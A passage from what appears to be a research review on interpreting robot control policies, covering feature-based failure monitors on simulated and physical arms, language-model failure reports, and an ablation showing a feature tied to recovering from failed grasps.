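| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 3% | 0.988 | 6% |
| Physical arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 13% | 0.74 | 13% |
| Physical arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0% | 0.61 | 13% |

In simulation, the monitor using named features was no less accurate and raised the alarm sooner, at a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. On the physical Franka arm, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. Operators cut off failing attempts after about two seconds, leaving little of each failure to detect. A variant chosen in advance did better, scoring 0.84 and 0.70.

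These alarms mostly detect failures that have already started. By then the camera may show a dropped bowl or an empty gripper, and the activations would reflect this whatever caused the mistake. An alarm that uses internal features would therefore have to outperform one that receives only the images and the robot's movements to show that the features add information.

Even if they did not, they could help explain a failure. Suppose a gripper closes short of a bowl while "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a decision to close too early, not as a mistake about where the bowl is. A language model turns such records into short reports. The reports were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and 3 of 8 for the pot-and-lid task on the physical arm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the limited list of concepts.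 One could test the explanation by suppressing "gripper closing next" just before the mistake and checking whether the arm continues to the bowl.

### Learning to recover from demonstrations

A policy that learns by imitation can correct its mistakes, but it may need examples of corrections in its training data to do so. The researchers who redirected robots between objects also found a feature in π0.5 that becomes active after a failed grasp. They used it to find recoveries in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and identified failures in about 6.5% of the episodes. They then fine-tuned the model without training it on the movements in those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training data.

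To test the resulting policy, they closed the gripper by hand before it reached an object and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The ordinary policy took an average of 3.1 seconds and the altered one 12.9 according to their results table, but 1.9 and 14.3 according to their text. Removing random moments had a much smaller effect. In normal trials the altered policy still completed every task, so the missing demonstrations had mainly affected recovery.

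These policies have no memory, so the robot must recognise a failed grasp from what it currently senses. The feature may respond to a closed gripper with no object in it, without representing failure. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would encounter its own failed grasps and could earn reward by recovering from them. Fine-tuning the altered policy with reinforcement learning would show whether recovery returns without demonstrations, and whether the same feature becomes active when it does.
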